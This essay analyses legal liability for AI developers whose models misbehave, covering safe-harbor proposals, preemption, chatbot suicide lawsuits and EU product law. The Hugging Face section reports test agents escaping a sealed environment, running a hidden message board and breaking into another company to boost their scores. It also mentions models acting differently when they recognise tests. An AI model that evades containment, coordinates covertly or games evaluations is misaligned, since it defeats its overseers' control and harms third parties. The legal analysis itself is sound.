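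Some proposals would set the standard of care before anyone is hurt. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to use. Each body would audit its developers once a year, and the commission would periodically audit the bodies. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes a similar system of independent verification.

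A certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators are not liable when a customer uses a phone to commit fraud.

The telephone comparison does not extend to misalignment, because a telephone cannot decide to commit fraud. Ball accepts this, and writes that a company could and likely should face liability if a model escaped from its own tests and began defrauding strangers. The main proposal would also not affect the freezer case, because the trucking firm did not misuse the agent.

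Ball proposes a variant that would matter more for alignment, in which a certified developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care against every tort claim. A plaintiff would then have to prove that the developer had been careless despite its certificate. Plaintiffs already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would change little unless the statute also required stronger proof than usual or told jurors to give the certificate special weight.

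With several competing certifiers, Ball's system could work somewhat like the respectable minority rule. Each certifier might approve a different approach to alignment, and a developer could follow any of them. Courts would no longer face the problem of counting schools of thought among five companies, because the commission would decide in advance which certifiers were independent and competent enough to qualify.

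SB 813, introduced in California in 2025 by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have put a version of this idea into law by giving legal protection to developers that a private body had certified. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the frontier AI laws enacted by mid-2026 includes SB 53 but not SB 813. Illinois has since made audits mandatory without offering protection from negligence claims in return, so legislators evidently do not need to offer that protection in order to require audits.

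### Protection for publishing a framework

Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have protected developers without any outside certification. A developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company with such a protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Code's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

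A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from a weapon or from a model's own criminal conduct. Oddly, if a developer's carelessness led a misaligned agent to seriously injure 99 people, all of them could sue for negligence, but if it injured 100, none could. Similarly, the warehouse owner could sue over $8 million of spoiled food, but the victims of a disaster that caused $1 billion of damage could not.

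The argument that only enormous claims threaten to bankrupt a developer supports capping damages or requiring insurance. It does not explain why victims of harms above the threshold should receive nothing, especially when the protocol had to contain only a "high-level summary" of the company's tests and safeguards and nobody had to approve it. The state senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. Illinois enacted SB 315 that summer.

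### Certainty, capture and frozen standards

The case for a safe harbor is strongest where experts disagree, because a jury's verdict is hardest to predict there. A developer would learn what it had to do before releasing a model, and people who understand the technology would set the rule. Ball fears that one badly reasoned verdict could set the American industry back by far more than a month, when every month matters in competition with China. Fathom argues that experts could also keep a standard up to date.

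Ball adds that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. By most estimates, only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for a compensation fund but a poor one for a safe harbor, under which victims of a certified developer would receive nothing.

Critics worry that developers would capture the certifiers, because developers would choose who certified them and many of the experts would come from the industry. Ball proposes limits on hiring and shareholding, and a severe penalty. If the commission revoked a careless certifier's license, every developer using that certifier would lose its protection, so each would have a reason to avoid a lax one. But with only about five leading developers, revoking one license might expose half the industry to lawsuits. The commission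 could easily hesitate to do that, and because developers would know this, the penalty might not deter them from choosing a lax certifier.

A fixed standard can also fall behind. Take the earlier invented example of a monitor that costs $400,000 a year and reduces expected losses by $750,000. Suppose it becomes available in March, and a certifier that updates its standard each January has not yet required it. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that leaves it out is careless. Under a complete safe harbor, the developer can wait ten months without risk, and the expected cost to outsiders is

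10/12 × $750,000 = $625,000.

This is the problem Learned Hand saw in the tug case, except that the lagging standard would now bind the court. A rebuttable presumption would avoid this problem because the plaintiff could show that the monitor was available and worth its cost, but it would give developers less certainty. Gallagher separately objects that an audit is worth little if the standard is weak. In financial auditing, an independent board writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's oversight, so companies do not write the rules their auditors apply.

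A safe harbor is easier to justify when certifiers can measure the danger, for example by checking whether a test environment is sealed off from the internet. Nobody can yet certify that a model will behave in use as it did in tests it may have recognized as tests. A certificate that covered this risk would shift it from the developer to third parties.

### Federal law and preemption

As of early December 2026, Congress had neither set a standard of care for frontier developers nor overridden state negligence law. It could do either, and the effect of an override would depend heavily on its wording.

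In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during a heart procedure. Congress had barred states from imposing safety "requirements" on approved medical devices that differed from the federal ones. The US Supreme Court held that "requirements" included the duties enforced in negligence suits, so the patient's claims failed. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued over a missing propeller guard after a boat's propeller killed his wife, who had fallen overboard. The federal statute barred a conflicting state "law or regulation", but the Court held that this phrase did not cover common-law claims, so he could sue.

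Federal rules can also displace a claim without mentioning it. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) concerned a car without an airbag. Regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and the Court held that a suit over the missing airbag would defeat that policy. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug maker could not avoid a claim over its warnings merely because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label. By analogy, a federal rule that deliberately let developers choose among alignment methods might bar claims that a developer chose the wrong one, but federal approval of a model probably would not be enough on its own to bar a claim.

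President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government would have to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal statute overrides the state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, but according to Gallagher, it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification to replace them.

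A federal AI law that barred negligence claims without requiring federal review would leave injured people worse off than *Riegel* did. Medical device makers escaped state claims only after federal reviewers had spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. Under such an AI law, a bystander could lose the right to sue over a model that no regulator had examined.

By contrast, a bipartisan group of senators pushed in the fall of 2026 for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, partly to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

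## The first lawsuits and ways to prove fault without a settled standard

Courts have started to hear claims against AI developers, but by early December 2026 no reported ruling had decided how much care a frontier developer must take over alignment. The first rulings dealt with preliminary questions, such as whether a case could go ahead and in which court. Some plaintiffs may never need a settled standard of care, because several doctrines let them recover damages without showing what a careful developer would have done.

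### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google for negligence, product liability and wrongful death, among other claims. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, refused nearly all of the defendants' requests to dismiss the case.

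At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's version of the facts is true and asks only whether the law would then provide a remedy. Conway therefore let the negligence claims proceed without deciding whether anyone had been careless. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but so early in the case she was not prepared to hold that they counted as speech. She also treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Lawyers disagree about how much that settled, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open.

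The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so no jury considered whether Character Technologies had met the standard of care.

### Raine and the other cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* pleads both negligence and strict product liability, each for defective design and failure to warn. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the strict liability claim depends partly on the argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

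The family also relies on OpenAI's own safety documents. In an October 2025 amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI twice loosened the rules on suicide and self-harm in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. If so, the earlier wording is good evidence that a stricter rule was feasible.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). These are mainly arguments about causation. OpenAI also said that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act," according to a statement carried by ThePrint.

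Edelson's answer separates this case from a pure alignment claim. If OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep people talking, the allegation is that it chose a dangerous goal, and a jury can judge that choice without knowing how to make a model pursue a goal reliably. The pleadings also allow a second theory, that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to steer suicidal users toward help and it sometimes did the opposite. Under that theory, the jury has to consider what training or testing would have corrected it.

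In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate Raine with eleven other suits. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that he paused all twelve until a trial judge was assigned. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling on duty, breach or causation in these cases had been reported by early December.

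Plaintiffs have kept adding legal theories. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, the doctrine that someone who takes on a protective task must perform it carefully. Gibson's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that three more suits followed in October, one concerning a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness and two concerning adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

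Some related lawsuits are in federal court. Emily Lyons sued over a murder and suicide that she attributes partly to ChatGPT, and OpenAI asked the judge to wait for a similar state case. The judge refused in April 2026 because the state case might not resolve hers (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The ruling did not address the standard of care.

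Other plaintiffs say OpenAI failed to act on a dangerous user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. In a California case, a woman said her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. In April 2026 a judge ordered that his account stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. No court could write an order to align a model that is as simple as an order to block an account.

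The closest verdict so far comes from a social media case. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The verdict suggests that jurors will readily apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care to software design, at least when they understand what the designers were trying to achieve.

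### The breach of Hugging Face

The first prominent suit over agents that escaped their developer's control concerns OpenAI's hacking tests in the summer of 2026. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail. The complaint draws much of its evidence from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and a separate report by METR.

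LASST alleges that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an internal research model without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. They could reach an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages, and turned it into a hidden message board. By May 26 they had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, and on June 26 they took administrator control of the internal copy.

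OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on July 5 and restarted the tests on July 7. The agents soon built another message board. On July 10 and 11, they used leaked credentials to request private data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They then uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal more credentials. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the company's systems to having administrator access across several clusters. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), about 1,200 agents had used the hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to get data that would raise their test scores.

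If these dates are right, Hugging Face would have a strong argument in an ordinary negligence case that OpenAI breached its duty of care, because OpenAI resumed the same kind of test two days after finding a compromised system. A jury could find that careless without deciding why the agents behaved as they did. It could do the same for the misconfigured test that let Claude models reach the internet. Hugging Face would still have to show a kind of damage that negligence law compensates, and stolen data may not qualify.

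But Hugging Face has not sued. Bot Mutiny quotes LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, who told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for this. LASST was not the victim of the breach, so it had to find another basis for its case.

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice. It alleges that OpenAI violated the state's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone to access it, without permission. LASST seeks an order barring OpenAI from violating the statute again, including through its agents, and seeks no damages.

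To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must have been injured itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the breach. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but only for work that served the group's existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI may argue that LASST's briefings fail that test.

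OpenAI called the breach a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit." No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026.

### What changes when the claim rests on a statute

Under section 502, LASST does not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, so the court does not need the Hand formula, custom or the respectable minority rule. But the court must consider what OpenAI knew, which is often unnecessary in a negligence case. A developer that honestly and foolishly believed its test environment was sealed may have been negligent, but it did not knowingly access anyone's computer.

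LASST argues that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused them to do so "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The second argument is more conventional. It would depend on what people at OpenAI understood when they restarted the tests on July 7. Knowing that agents had once reached the internet is not quite the same as knowing that they would break into another company.

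The argument about the agents is newer and harder to assess. According to the METR report that LASST cites, some of the agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical." If a human employee had written that, a court would have good evidence of what the employee knew and might attribute that knowledge to the employer. Courts have no settled rule for treating a model's reasoning the same way.

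LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm." The defendant therefore can't argue that a model's own choices broke the chain of causation, an argument Choi already found unpersuasive. A developer may still offer other evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

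The section is unlikely to settle the question of knowledge, though. It removes a defense, but LASST still has to prove knowledge as part of its own case. OpenAI could say that nobody at the company knew of the break-in without blaming the agents for it. The section is similarly limited in a negligence case, where a plaintiff who defeats the autonomy argument still has to prove breach.

Four of the coordinated ChatGPT suits raise the same difficulty by using criminal statutes to argue negligence per se. All four cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one adds the state's manslaughter law, according to Spill's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The legislature wrote these statutes for human offenders, so a court would have to decide who acted deliberately when a model encouraged a user's suicide and nobody at the company intended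 it to.

The choice of statute also affects the remedy. LASST wants to change how OpenAI runs its tests, while Florida wants a much broader order. Its attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, asked a court in late September to block the company from developing models without independent oversight. To write an order that a company can follow, a judge may have to specify which safeguards are enough, so the court could still have to define proper care at the end of the case.

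### Res ipsa loquitur

Where no statute applies, a plaintiff may still be able to prove breach from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man walking below. He could not say what the warehouse staff had done wrong. The court held that barrels do not fall out of windows without negligence, and that the warehouse owner had to supply any innocent explanation. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself."

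Before negligence can be inferred from an accident, American courts traditionally require that the accident be of a kind that does not usually happen without negligence, that something under the defendant's control caused it, and that the plaintiff did not cause it. If these conditions are met, a jury in most states may infer negligence but does not have to.

An alignment failure often will not satisfy the first condition. Suppose developers release 1,000 agents, 200 of them carelessly and 800 with reasonable care. Each careless release has a 3 percent chance of a destructive accident, and each careful one a 1 percent chance. The expected number of accidents is then

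200 × 0.03 = 6 from careless releases, and

800 × 0.01 = 8 from careful ones.

Carelessness triples the risk, but only 6 accidents in 14, or 43 percent, involve it. An accident alone therefore does not show that the developer was probably negligent. If better methods reduced the risk of a careful release to 0.25 percent, careful releases would cause only 2 accidents, and 6 out of 8, or 75 percent, would involve negligence. These figures are invented, but they show that res ipsa loquitur becomes more useful to plaintiffs as alignment methods improve. The doctrine will seldom help them as long as even the best developers cannot prevent failures.

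It fits containment failures much better. A properly disconnected test environment seldom lets an agent reach the public internet, so an escape is some evidence that someone set up the environment badly. Control is also easier to prove when the model was running on the developer's own machines. If the agent was running on a customer's computer, the developer can point to the customer's instructions, and if the customer downloaded the model, the developer may have no control at all.

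Plaintiffs have sometimes persuaded courts to relax the control requirement. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not tell which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The California Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against all of them, since they knew what had happened and he did not. Someone injured by an AI agent might make the same argument against the developer, the company that deployed it and the contractor that built its test environment. The analogy is weaker if those companies, unlike the medical staff, did not share responsibility for the person who was injured.

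### A malfunction doctrine for negligence

Ramakrishnan proposes a rule that would help plaintiffs in many cases where res ipsa loquitur would not. Product liability law already lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), for example, a family blamed a fatal house fire on their refrigerator's wiring, though they could not identify the exact defect. The manufacturer argued that the fire started with grease on the stove. New York's highest court sent the case to a jury because the family's experts had offered evidence against that explanation.

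Ramakrishnan would bring a similar malfunction doctrine into negligence. If a model behaved in a way closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence of breach. The doctrine would cover an agent that hacks a stranger's freezers, since a person who did that would be committing a crime, but probably not one that picks a poor supplier for its user.

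The doctrine would only get the plaintiff to a jury. The developer could still call witnesses to describe how it trained, tested and monitored the model, and to explain why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable. It could also argue that the model had not malfunctioned because a user had instructed it to act as it did or tricked it into doing so, or that somebody else had altered the model. A jury that believed this evidence should find for the developer.

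The main argument for this rule is that the developer has the evidence. An outsider may not know which model caused the harm, let alone what its developer tested for, and hiring an alignment expert to find out could cost more than a modest claim is worth. A careful developer should be able to use its own records to prove it was careful. It may also be unfair to let a company avoid trial because the victim cannot identify a mistake that the company's own engineers cannot find.

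The objection is that the inference may be false. In the example with 14 accidents, 8 involved careful developers, who could all face a jury that had just heard how a machine committed something like a crime. Hindsight would count heavily against them. If juries usually found for the victim, the rule would amount to strict liability, even though no legislature or court had openly chosen it. Justice Utter thought the court had done this in the glaucoma case. A judge could reduce the problem by telling jurors that even careful developers have such failures and that the malfunction does not require a finding of negligence.

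Ramakrishnan also wants courts to widen the duty of care so that developers have a duty to prevent some purely financial or emotional injuries when their models behave like serious human wrongdoers. If an agent stole a company's private data, the company could then sue without proving property damage. Adopting both this change and the malfunction doctrine could expose developers to many more claims, so courts may prefer to adopt only one.

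### Strict liability and punitive damages

Strict liability avoids the dispute about what counts as careful alignment. Choi prefers it for the near term, and law professor Gabriel Weil makes the most ambitious case for it in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Weil argues that courts should treat the development of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they do blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage.

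Developers have said that nobody can guarantee alignment, which supports the claim that danger remains despite reasonable care. Experts disagree about whether that danger is highly significant, for the same reasons they disagree about breach. It is also arguable whether the activity is in common usage. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models, so the answer depends largely on whether the court considers the activity to be using AI or building it.

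Weil also proposes using punitive damages to deter catastrophes. A company cannot pay for harm larger than its assets and insurance, so ordinary damages give it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. Courts would make up for this by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where a similar failure caused harm that a company could pay for.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and its developer could pay only $100 billion. The expected harm that nobody could collect is

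0.0001 × $900 billion = $90 million.

Suppose also that the same weakness has a 5 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage. To make the developer bear the whole expected cost in advance, a court would have to add

$90 million ÷ 0.05 = $1.8 billion

to the award in that smaller case. That is 90 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution. Punitive damages also normally require something worse than carelessness, so Weil's proposal would need a considerable change in the law.

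Strict liability relieves the jury of deciding whether the developer was careful, but the jury would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to set the punitive award. If one expert put that chance at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, the award would be 100 times as large under the second estimate. The disagreement among experts would then affect how much the developer paid instead of whether it paid. A legislature could partly avoid this problem by fixing the multiplier in advance.

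Strict liability also has a drawback for victims. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, summarized in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that scholars who favor strict liability ignore how much it would raise the cost of compensating injuries through insurance. Ramakrishnan's concern about public benefits that never appear in a developer's revenue also counts against strict liability. Both objections are stronger for ordinary accidents from useful services than for a hazardous internal test, where the public gains less and the developer can more easily contain the danger.

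### Product liability in the United States

American product liability law is called strict, but its strictness depends on the kind of defect. A seller is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle in a million. For a design defect, the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which is close to asking what a careful manufacturer would have done.

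Misaligned behavior does not fit easily into either category. Every copy of a model has the same weights, which suggests a design defect, but the model also does something its developer never intended, which suggests a manufacturing defect. If a court called misalignment a manufacturing defect, a developer could not defend itself by proving that it had used the best known methods, whereas under a design defect claim, experts would again have to argue about which methods were reasonable. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* criticizes the Restatement for defining malfunctions by the maker's intent, because that definition leaves little room for asking what consumers expected.

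California gives plaintiffs more help with design claims. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff can also prove that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Shifting the burden of proof this way could decide a case where two experts disagree about whether a monitor would have worked. If the jurors find them equally convincing, the plaintiff loses a negligence claim but wins the design claim.

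Product liability's weakness is its scope, which is limited in ways that negligence is not. Some courts doubt that software is a product. Even if ChatGPT is one, OpenAI had not sold the research model that broke into Hugging Face to anybody. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment and open release of model weights among the activities that product liability may not cover. Product liability also developed largely to protect consumers, and consumers' expectations offer little guidance on what an agent should do to a stranger's computer.

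### The new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect, and courts may consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

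The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use, a rule that resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal. It must also presume one if the defendant refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

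A manufacturer has a defense if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is much narrower than a defense based on custom. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice, interpreting the same defense in the earlier directive, held that the test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the industry usually does. A developer that followed standard industry practice could therefore lose the defense because of a respected minority view, or even a single published experiment.

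Developers may argue in their defense that nobody could have found a harmful tendency in a model that behaved well whenever it recognized a test. A 1995 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggests a reply. A mineral water bottle had exploded because of a tiny crack, and the court held that this kind of defense does not cover a danger the manufacturer already knows about, even if no method can detect it in the particular bottle. On that reasoning, developers that publicly acknowledge the risk of misalignment could not rely on their inability to find it in one model. A developer might answer that a general warning about misalignment is less specific than knowledge that bottles crack.

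The defense also depends on when the manufacturer controlled the product. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it may have to use what researchers learn after its release. National governments can remove the defense for some kinds of product, so the result may vary between EU countries.

Many victims of misaligned agents will still fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It would therefore do more for a family suing over a chatbot than for the owner of the warehouse whose freezers an agent switched off or a company in Hugging Face's position. The warehouse owner and the company would have to rely on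 national negligence law.

### The American Law Institute's project

In the United States, the American Law Institute is drafting principles on civil liability for AI. Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, are writing them as the project's reporters. When the Institute announced the project in 2024, Geistfeld explained that there was not yet enough case law to restate. The Institute therefore chose principles, which recommend rules to courts and legislatures and need not describe existing law.

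The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so its principles may offer little guidance on purely financial losses or stolen data. The Institute has announced no completion date. Courts will not have to follow the principles once they appear, though judges facing their first alignment case may find a detailed proposal useful. Even Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.
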